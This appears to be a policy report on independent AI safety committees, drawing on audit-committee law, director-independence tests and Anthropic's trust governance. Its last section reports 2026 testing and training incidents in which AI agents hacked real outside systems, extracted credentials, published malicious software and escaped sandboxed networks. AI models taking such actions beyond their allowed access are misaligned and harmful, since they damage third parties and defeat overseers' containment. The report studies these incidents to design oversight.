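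Romano reviewed 16 studies of audit committee independence. Ten found no benefit from full independence, whether they measured financial performance or accounting problems, and an eleventh had inconsistent results. Five found a benefit, but she considered three of those unreliable because their methods were flawed. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than having every member independent. If so, Congress mandated the less useful feature, because it required full independence but only required companies to disclose whether the committee had a financial expert.

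Romano's tally is a good reason not to assume that full independence works, but it doesn't prove that it fails. A study can miss a real effect if it has too few companies or a poor measure of misconduct, so ten studies without a significant result are weaker evidence than they seem. Romano also stresses that the studies cannot establish cause, because well-run companies may choose better committees. Most of the companies in Klein's sample already had an independent majority, so we can learn little from such comparisons about a committee that management controls completely. Frontier developers starting without any committee could be much closer to that situation.

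Other evidence supports full independence. Bradbury, Mak and Tan (2006), in *Board Characteristics, Audit Committee Characteristics and Abnormal Accruals*, studied companies in Singapore and Malaysia and found that audit committees were effective only when every member was independent. The benefit appeared only where the abnormal accruals raised reported income. To keep some inside knowledge on a safety committee, a legislator could let a safety researcher from the developer attend as an observer without a vote. Rule 10A-3 lets certain representatives of a foreign company's affiliates sit on its audit committee in this way.

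*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) assessed the Act as a whole by reviewing 120 papers. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved. Costs were substantial and weighed most heavily on smaller companies, though they fell over time. According to the D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review concluded that many of the critics' dire predictions had not come true, but that it was hard to show that the Act had done more good than harm. The Act changed many things at once, so its effects cannot all be attributed to its audit committee rules.

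MFDF's *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017) describes a University of Michigan paper arguing that American rules rely too heavily on independent directors and give too little weight to shareholders' control of top management. More power for shareholders might improve a company's accounts, but it would do less to protect people outside the company whom an unsafe model could harm.

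The evidence on expertise is the easiest to apply. A safety committee law could require at least one member who understands how developers test and safeguard frontier models, whereas section 407 lets companies explain why they have no expert. Expertise alone may not be enough, since Enron's audit committee included an accounting professor. The law could also require committees to publish how often they delayed a release and why. Safety committees would still be harder to study than audit committees. Hundreds of companies publish comparable accounts every year, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the disasters a safety committee is supposed to prevent may be too rare to show whether the committees work.

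## Who counts as an independent member

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit committee member's independence depends mostly on fees and shareholdings. Someone who meets that standard could still be reluctant to delay an AI release if the chief executive recruited them, or unable to argue for a delay if they can't follow the test results.

### The parts of independence

The most obvious ties are financial. A member should not gain or lose much from a release, or from staying on good terms with management, whether through fees, shares or a contract with the member's own firm. Employment can also create ties that last after the job ends. For example, a former head of research might have to judge a model that her old team built with methods she chose.

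The power to remove members is probably more important than the power to appoint them. A chief executive who appoints a member has to guess how that person will vote, but one who can remove members can see how they vote first. If management can replace two members after the committee blocks a release, the model may still come out soon afterward.

Serving for too short or too long a time can weaken a member's independence. New members rely on staff to explain how the company works, while someone who has served for 12 years has approved many of the decisions now in question. A single term of perhaps six years would give members time to learn without having to worry about reappointment.

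Personal ties include family, friendship and looser connections, such as having studied under an executive. Technical ability is a matter of competence, but a lack of it can have the same effect as a conflict of interest, because a member who cannot understand an evaluation report has to accept management's account of it.

A statute could define members as independent if they and their close family have no significant financial stake in the developer, its releases or its competitors, and they have not worked for the developer within a set number of years. It would also require that management have no power to appoint or remove them, that their time on the committee be limited, and that they have no close personal tie to an executive. Finally, they would have to understand the evidence well enough to challenge it, though the law could relax this condition for some members if several others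 met it.

### The stock exchange's fixed tests

Existing law only partly covers who counts as independent. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires a listed company's board to find that an independent director has no "material relationship" with the company. It also disqualifies some people outright, including anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years or has a close relative who has been an executive officer there in that time. The same applies to anyone who received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of that period, not counting board fees and pensions.

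A director also doesn't count as independent if they currently work for a company that paid the listed company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of their employer's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years.

Fixed limits are easy to apply, and candidates can check them before accepting the job. But they leave out a lot that would matter on a safety committee. The exchange does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying by itself, because it is concerned with independence from management. A member with $20 million of the developer's shares could therefore qualify, despite a clear interest in an early release.

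Donations to charities and universities do not count towards the limit on business dealings. The company has to disclose a donation only if it is large and an independent director is an executive officer of the organisation that received it. The tests also set no maximum length of service. The board makes the general finding about its own members, so a candidate's future colleagues decide whether a tie is serious enough to matter.

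### Oracle and the Stanford professors

Delaware's courts have traditionally assessed independence separately for each director and each decision. The judge Leo Strine (2003) applied this approach in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* to a committee that looked very independent. Shareholders had accused four directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares while knowing that earnings would disappoint. Oracle formed a committee of two directors to decide whether to pursue the claims.

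Both members were tenured professors at Stanford who had joined the board after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and their 1,110-page report recommended dropping the case.

The plaintiffs then found connections that the report had left out or played down. One accused director was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the committee members. A second had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a family foundation that had given it $11.7 million. Ellison had discussed paying for a $170 million scholarship programme there but later dropped the idea.

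None of the accused could take away the professors' jobs, and neither professor had to raise money for the university. Strine accepted this but still refused to let the committee end the lawsuit. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and people also care about friendship, colleagues and their standing in an institution. He thought the connections would have been on the professors' minds and could have made them harsher or more lenient, but he did not find that they had been biased.

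The outcome depended partly on who had the burden of proof. H2O's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* explains that a committee trying to end a lawsuit must prove its own independence, so social ties that might not matter earlier in a case can become a problem. In other situations, the burden usually falls on the plaintiff. According to LexBlog's *Update on Director Independence* (2019), someone who challenged a director over financial ties generally had to show that the ties were large enough to affect that director's impartiality. A $50,000 consulting contract might influence a junior academic but not a billionaire. A safety committee law could make the developer prove that the committee's members are independent, since the developer knows far more about them than outsiders do.

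Strine also observed that it is easier to refuse a colleague permission in advance than to have the company sue that colleague. This suggests that the standard of independence for a safety committee could be somewhat looser than for Oracle's committee. But the safety committee's members would have to refuse the same executives repeatedly, with a great deal of money at stake each time.

Strine criticised the stock exchanges' definitions of independence as "blanket labels" that ignore the decision a director has to make, but he conceded that his own approach made outcomes harder to predict and that Delaware's courts had applied it inconsistently. A court might also take a year to decide that a safety committee member had been too close to management, and by then millions of people would have used the AI model. A safety committee law therefore needs fixed tests that apply before anyone votes.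 It could add a general question like Strine's to cover ties that its drafters did not foresee.

### Delaware's 2025 presumption

In 2025 Delaware gave stock exchange rules more weight in determining whether a director is independent. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) requires courts to presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party, if the board has found the director independent under exchange rules. Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Under the act, nomination by someone with an interest in the transaction is not, by itself, evidence against a director. The state's supreme court upheld the amendments in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds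 Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

*Ayers v. Foley*, the first ruling on the presumption, shows how hard it is to overcome. The case, described in Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, concerned a $50 million share award to William Foley, the founder and chairman of an insurance company. Some of the directors had collected a decade of fees for serving on the boards of his other companies. Some had also invested alongside him in sports teams, including the Vegas Golden Knights. The court found these ties insufficient. In *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, Bouchard, Darby and Lu stress that plaintiffs need strong facts and cannot succeed by piling up trivial ones. In an earlier case, described by Morris James, a Delaware court treated co-owning a sports team as a sign of a close personal relationship.

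The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, opposed the presumption. In a letter quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), it pointed out that exchange findings generally rely on questionnaires that directors fill in themselves, so a conflict that a director does not disclose can go unnoticed. For example, the Oracle committee's own report omitted most of the donations. The 2025 act lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect these questionnaires, but people outside the company have no such right. A safety committee law should therefore require developers to publish members' relevant interests.

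Delaware's definition would also leave a larger gap if a legislator borrowed it for safety committees, because it misses conflicts between shareholders and the public. A "material interest" under the act excludes benefits that go to the company or its shareholders generally. If a model's release raises the share price, every shareholder gains, so a director who makes $1 million from the rise has no material interest in the release. The definition excludes these shared benefits because the law is designed to stop insiders from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense.

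### Who appointed the directors

Delaware law gives little weight to who nominated a director, but some evidence suggests that it matters. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) asked whether directors appointed after the chief executive took office monitor that person less closely. They measured "co-option" as the share of the board made up of such directors. A second measure counted only the independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive took office.

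Suppose a board has ten directors, nine of them independent under exchange rules, and six of those nine joined after the current chief executive started. By the usual measure, the board is 90% independent. But 60% of its directors are co-opted, meaning they joined after the chief executive started, and only 30% are both independent and not co-opted.

Coles and colleagues found that as co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay also rose, without a matching increase in its link to performance, and their companies invested more. The share of independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office predicted how well the board monitored better than the usual count of independent directors did. The results held after the researchers accounted for the chief executive's tenure, which matters because long-serving executives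 have had more time to fill their boards.

Pokharel (2015) says in *Co-Opted Boards (Digest Summary)* that directors who arrive after the chief executive have an allegiance to that person. This goes a little further than the evidence, because the study observed firings, pay and investment, not loyalty. A board might also keep a chief executive through a bad year because it has good reasons to trust them.

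A later study, *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, linked such boards to more innovation, mainly through their independent directors. Like Coles and colleagues, it found that the chief executive's pay and job depended less on performance at companies with more of these directors, but it treated this as a benefit because executives who worry less about losing their jobs can take more risks. Shareholders may well want that, but a safety committee exists partly to stop a company from taking certain risks. The same tolerance for risk would be a weakness there, although neither study measured safety.

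The findings are hard to apply directly to AI developers still run by a founder. If the chief executive has been there from the beginning, almost every director is co-opted, and a rule favouring directors who predate the chief executive would leave nobody to choose from. A law for these companies would have to let someone else choose the members.

### Ties peculiar to AI

Many potential members have financial interests in companies that supply developers. Shareholders in chipmakers and cloud computing companies gain when developers train and run more models. The NYSE expects boards to consider a director's shares in such a supplier, but sets no limit on them. A ban on owning any of these shares would be impractical, since anyone with an ordinary pension may own a few through a fund. The law could restrict direct holdings and exempt diversified funds.

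Academic researchers may depend on a developer for grants, free computing time or early access to its models. Early access might be harder to replace than grants, because no other funder can provide it. Similarly, a professional model evaluator may hesitate to vote against a release if her firm hopes to renew its contract with the developer, and she could also have to judge her own firm's report.

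Former employees often keep shares after they leave. If those shares are hard to sell, they can make up most of a person's wealth for years, which gives that person a financial reason to approve the company's releases. Someone who left for a competitor has the opposite incentive, because blocking a release could raise the value of their new shares. The definition proposed above therefore covers stakes in competitors too.

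Foundations create a less visible tie. A foundation officer may own none of the developer's stock, but if the foundation's wealth is mostly in that stock, its grants and staff depend on the developer's valuation. A charity whose main donors made their money from the developer is in the same position. An independence test limited to a member's own finances would miss both ties.

### Five candidates

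Suppose that a listed developer is choosing members for its safety committee and considers five people, all invented.

The first is a tenured professor of computer science, whose university received $3 million from the developer for her research group. The second left the developer four years ago and owns $20 million of its shares outright. The third is chief executive of a customer that has $50 billion in annual revenue and pays the developer $400 million a year. The fourth runs a testing firm that earns $900,000 of its $10 million revenue from the developer. The fifth is a retired judge with no technical background, whom the developer's chief executive recruited because they are old friends.

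The table applies each test to a release that the chief executive wants. The Delaware entries are predictions, because courts rarely review such decisions and would want more facts.

| Candidate | NYSE fixed limits | Delaware, case by case | Delaware's 2025 presumption | Definition proposed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Passes | Doubtful, because her group relies on the developer | Could go either way | Fails on money |
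| Former employee | Passes | Probably passes, because other shareholders gain too | Probably holds | Fails on money |
| Customer's chief executive | Passes | Depends on how much the customer needs the new model | Probably holds | Fails on money |
| Head of testing firm | Passes | Probably fails | Could go either way | Fails on money |
| Retired judge | Passes | Uncertain, because courts differ on friendship | Probably holds | Fails on appointment, friendship and technical ability |

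All five pass the exchange's fixed limits. The customer's chief executive would pass even if the customer paid the developer $1 billion a year, which is 2% of the customer's revenue. The testing firm gets 9% of its income from the developer, but its head passes because the amount is below $1 million. The stricter ban on fees for audit committee members might apply to her.

The board could still reject any of the five under its general duty to look for material relationships. But a board that wanted an agreeable committee could appoint them all, disclose what the exchange requires and call them independent.

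### Would anyone qualify?

Rejecting all five also illustrates the main objection to strict rules, which is that they might leave committees of honest people who cannot follow the evidence. People learn to test and safeguard frontier models mostly by working for developers, doing research that developers support or evaluating models under contract, so a law that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude most people with these skills. The professor, for example, would probably ask better questions than the retired judge, who has no financial conflict.

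The number of people needed is small, though. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each had a committee of five, including two technical experts, they would need 30 members, 12 of them technical experts. A wider law would require more, and some candidates will not want the job, but finding 12 is possible. Legislators can also enlarge the pool in several ways.

Recusal, where a member steps aside from a decision that affects their own interests, is the simplest remedy for a conflict of interest. It would work for the head of the testing firm if the committee were only choosing which evaluator to hire. It would not work for the former employee, because his shares could gain from every release, and stepping aside from all of those decisions would leave him with very little to do.

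A candidate who owns shares in the developer would do better to sell them before joining the committee. This would remove the conflict of interest and still let the committee use the candidate's knowledge. The law could require the developer to buy the shares at a fair price if no other buyer were available. Putting the shares in a trust would not solve the problem, because the candidate would still know what the trust owned. Selling might bring a large tax bill, so some candidates would refuse.

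A cooling-off period keeps people off the committee for some time after they leave a developer. The NYSE uses three years. That might be too long for AI, because several generations of models could appear in that time and an expert's knowledge would go out of date. One year might be enough for a researcher who has sold all their shares and never worked on the models under review. A former chief scientist should probably wait longer, because the current models may still reflect their decisions.

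An AI law could let a public authority or a scientific academy, rather than management, choose the safety committee's members. Listed companies normally leave director nominations to a committee of independent directors, but the NYSE lets an outside party nominate directors where a contract or other legal duty gives it that right. Members chosen by an outside body would not owe their jobs to the chief executive, and management should have no power to remove them either. Because an outside body can make poor or political appointments, the law should require it to consider expertise and publish its reasons.

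Finally, a committee could combine voting members, who must meet the full definition, with non-voting observers, who need not. The right to attend as an observer could extend beyond the developer's own researchers to outside experts such as the professor, who could then keep her research funding. The voting members should also meet without the observers, because experts who explain all the evidence can influence a decision even if they have no vote.

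## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and board safety committee

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, already chooses some of the company's directors and has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. The board also has its own safety and risk committee.

### How the trust works

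When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that company law pushes directors to put shareholders first. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the public's interests, but the public cannot make them do so. Anthropic therefore made the trust a shareholder with a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect certain directors but no right to the company's profits.

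Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law, which means it serves a stated purpose. Its purpose matches the company's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long term. An ordinary trust instead holds property for particular people, such as someone's children, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it.

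The trust gained its board seats gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic promised the trust this majority within four years and said the slow handover would let the company correct mistakes in an experimental structure.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. They own no shares in Anthropic and draw no salary from it, according to R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026). A trustee who wants another term needs the other trustees' support, not the chief executive's. This is much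 more independence than stock exchange rules require, although the company chose the first trustees and still has a say in choosing new ones.

Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five trustees. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, alongside Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January. If he is still serving, all five seats are filled.

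### A short-lived majority

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board and announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The board has seven seats, so the trust must have filled four, but the company had publicly credited it with only three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, deduced by elimination that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

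One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings) and three elected by shareholders (Yasmin Razavi, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter himself if the trust's three directors had tried to stop a release that the others supported. The trust was partly responsible, because it had the right to fill the seat and had left it vacant for months.

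The fourth seat may also have come with a condition after Anthropic sold shares to the public. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board with three directors elected by the trust, three elected by other shareholders, and a seventh nominated by the trust. The seventh cannot join or leave without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. These details need some caution because HeadTopics compiled the account partly with AI from other outlets' reporting, and it gives the founders' share of the vote as 51% instead of 50.1%. But they would explain why Anthropic's prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors. If the account is right, the trust can fill three seats freely but needs the founders' agreement to fill the fourth, which would give it a majority.

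### What the share sale changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The prospectus sets out five classes of stock. The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
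| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing Class T directors |

The founders hold their single Class F share through Founder LLC. Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders together own only about 10% of the company.

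Anthropic's public shareholders have votes, but they cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), overstated this when it complained that they will have "zero voice" in how the company is run.

The founders' control could help or hurt safety. Public investors may well want models released sooner, but they will find it hard to force earlier releases. Anthropic also warns them that it might delay or give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, who are among the people a safety committee is supposed to restrain. A long delay to a major model would also be expensive whoever controlled the votes, because Anthropic has large computing commitments. Rijo (2026), in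 *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found $895.4 billion of these commitments in an amended version of the prospectus.

Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. A controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's power over the board therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that may limit that power.

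Reuters also reports that once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to be largely in charge until then and the trust to run Anthropic afterward.

### Who can change or abolish the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains seats. Anthropic did not give any percentages in its announcement.

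loops found no clause in the charter in force before the share sale that let shareholders override the trust. Turning its stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent, as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win an ordinary vote but would fall short of any normal supermajority, so they would need allies. Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might side with the trust. But many employees became millionaires on paper when the company listed, and they could lose money if the trust held back an important model. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, OpenAI's staff,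 who also held valuable equity, helped get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive five days after the board fired him in 2023.

### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee had two members when Anthropic filed its prospectus, Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust appointed both to the board, so Anthropic has something close to the kind of committee this report covers, with members chosen by people who have no money in the company. This is also an improvement on 2025, when Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down for having no designated risk committee.

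The committee's powers are less clear. The Reuters report names its members but mentions no power to delay or stop a release, and Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who makes the final decision. Unless its charter gives it more authority, the committee can only recommend a delay, which the full board can ignore. The committee also has only two members, so it has no majority when they disagree.

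Neither member made his career in AI research, but Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it is like to delay a valuable product until the safety evidence is ready. In his industry, a regulator makes the final decision on whether to approve a product.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must have an independent audit committee, but no listing rule requires a safety committee. The board could therefore presumably abolish its safety committee.

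### Could the trust stop a release?

The trust has no general power to block a model, and it cannot dismiss executives. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the prospectus. The trust can only change who sits on the board, and the board can then replace the chief executive.

The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Selling access to a model through an app probably doesn't count as transferring it, since Anthropic keeps the model.

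Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy goes further. According to GovAI, it requires the trust's approval as well as the board's, but only when Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk. This is the closest the trust comes to a veto. According to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, the trust can also request an external review of the company's risk reports, though a blog post is a weak source for such an important power. A review could give the trustees evidence that management had not selected, but requesting one is not the same as holding the model until the review is finished. Anthropic could also remove both powers by rewriting the policy.

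Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a model in ten days with safeguards they think are too weak. They could advise the company to wait. If it refused, they could ask their directors to raise the matter with the board, and replace any director who wouldn't. A new director would need time to understand the evidence, and even three determined directors would need a fourth vote. The model might be public by then. The trust is better suited to choosing cautious directors years before such a decision arises.

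Anthropic seems to have intended this. It said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, but that the trust could ensure the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate models carefully rather than always try to be first to market.

There is no well-documented case of the trust delaying or changing a release. Anthropic describes the trustees as advising its board and leadership on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, but this general description doesn't show that the advice has changed anything. Private advice might have worked without outsiders knowing, so the trust could be more or less influential than it looks.

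### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave directors a commitment they could cite. It "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fall behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a longtime critic who says employees often compared the policy to the ropes that held Ulysses to his mast.

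Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A director who wants to delay a model therefore can no longer simply hold management to its promise, and has to argue that waiting is worthwhile even if a rival does not wait. The change came two months before the trust's appointees became a board majority, so it tells us little about how such a majority would behave.

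Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she asked whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei's new promise is stronger, but the trust cannot enforce it.

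### Is the trust too weak?

While Anthropic was still private, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the critics' main argument, that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Secrecy made this harder to judge, and in October 2026 loops was still asking for the trust agreement and for a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can appoint. Trustees may also avoid the kind of conflict the trust was created for if they know that others can abolish it.

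Defenders can reply that the trust's power is worth having even if a supermajority can take it away. Overriding the trust would be public, and the trustees could explain their objections or resign. Anthropic also had a sensible reason for the failsafe, since people rarely design a new institution correctly on the first attempt. Without a way to change the trust, nobody could fix it if the trustees turned out to be reckless or incompetent. The share sale may also have made the trust safer from outside investors. If the founders' share counts in the vote, the other shareholders cannot assemble a supermajority without them.

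Anthropic also regards the trust's lack of direct control over executives as a strength. After OpenAI's board fired Altman, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't, according to Time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, told TheWrap that stability was key, though she thought a similar crisis was still possible. But stability is a better reason to deny the trust the power to fire the chief executive than to deny it the power to stop a release. A trust that can only replace directors has to start a fight over control of the whole company to delay one model. If it could delay releases directly, it could cause much less disruption.

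The other criticism concerns expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, but more recent trustees come mainly from national security, economics, physics and law.

These backgrounds are more relevant than they sound. Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, and Stubbs has spent his career weighing experimental evidence. Shah said that Bernanke had guided the country through a financial crisis with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment." The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires judging people well more than being able to read a model's test results.

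That defence would be more convincing if the trust had chosen directors with the missing expertise. Its three appointees in October were a drug company executive, the co-founder of Netflix and a former White House official. They may all be willing to say no to the founders, but they would need someone else to tell them when a model was dangerous.

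## Which decisions the committee should control

Several serious AI incidents in 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models, so a committee with power only over public releases would have had no decision to make about them. Deployment also covers more than public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under that definition, a developer deploys a model when its own engineers start working with it, when a dozen customers try it, or when anyone can download it.

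### Eight decisions

A safety committee law should separately name each decision the committee controls, because at each later stage the committee knows more about the model but can usually prevent less harm.

| Decision | What the committee could know | What a stop would still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The planned computing power, results from smaller models and the security of the site | Every risk from the model, including theft and accidents during training |
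| Giving a model tools or internet access in training or tests | How well the test environment is sealed and how earlier versions behaved | Attacks on outside systems |
| Internal deployment | Test results for a nearly finished model | Misuse by staff and damage to the developer's own systems |
| Limited release | Full test results and the record of staff use | Nearly all misuse by outsiders |
| General release | How the first customers used the model and got around its safeguards | Misuse on a large scale |
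| Publishing the model's weights | How easily users could strip out the safeguards | All misuse of downloaded copies, but only before publication |
| A major update | How the new version differs from the one the committee reviewed | Harm from the added abilities |
| Withdrawal | Real incidents and complaints | Further harm through the developer's own service |

The committee knows least when training starts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers, so the committee would often be guessing if it vetoed a run at this stage. Checkpoints during training would give it better evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run,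 in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The committee could review those documents while the model was still in an isolated environment.

The law should require stronger evidence of safety for publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, than for offering the same model through an app, because the developer can shut off the app but cannot recall downloaded copies.

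Withdrawing a released model needs a different procedure from approving a release. Management would ask the committee for permission to release a model but wouldn't need permission to keep it running, so the committee would need the right to open a review itself.

### The testing and training incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, while trying to complete tests of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two models took part, but the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a committee with authority only over releases might never have reviewed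 it.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. About a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The June alert also led responders to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. If OpenAI had needed a committee's approval to continue after any unauthorised internet access, it would probably have stopped the agents weeks before the break-in, assuming the internal team reported what it saw.

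Anthropic had less warning. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside testing partner's environment had live internet access, although the models' prompt stated that it had none. One model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it had reached by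 then had not noticed anything.

Even a thorough release review would have missed this problem, because the committee would have examined a version with the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally available models. Anthropic ran the tests without those safeguards, which it believes would have blocked the attacks. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing before deployment.

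It is less clear that a committee with wider powers would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Neither the company nor its partner knew about the internet connection, so management would have told the committee that the test environment had no internet access, and the members would probably have approved the tests. They could have helped only by requiring someone to check for a connection first. Anthropic has since added this check to the practices it asks its outside testers to follow, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

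Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did so in a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which then took a series of unauthorised actions online. A company's committee can't direct the institute, but it could set the conditions under which the company hands over a model with reduced safeguards.

Training can go wrong in the same way. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was still in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.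 No court has tested that claim yet.

### Internal deployment

Employees often use a more dangerous version of a model than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change company code or start training runs. A developer could use such a model to build its successor without ever releasing the original.

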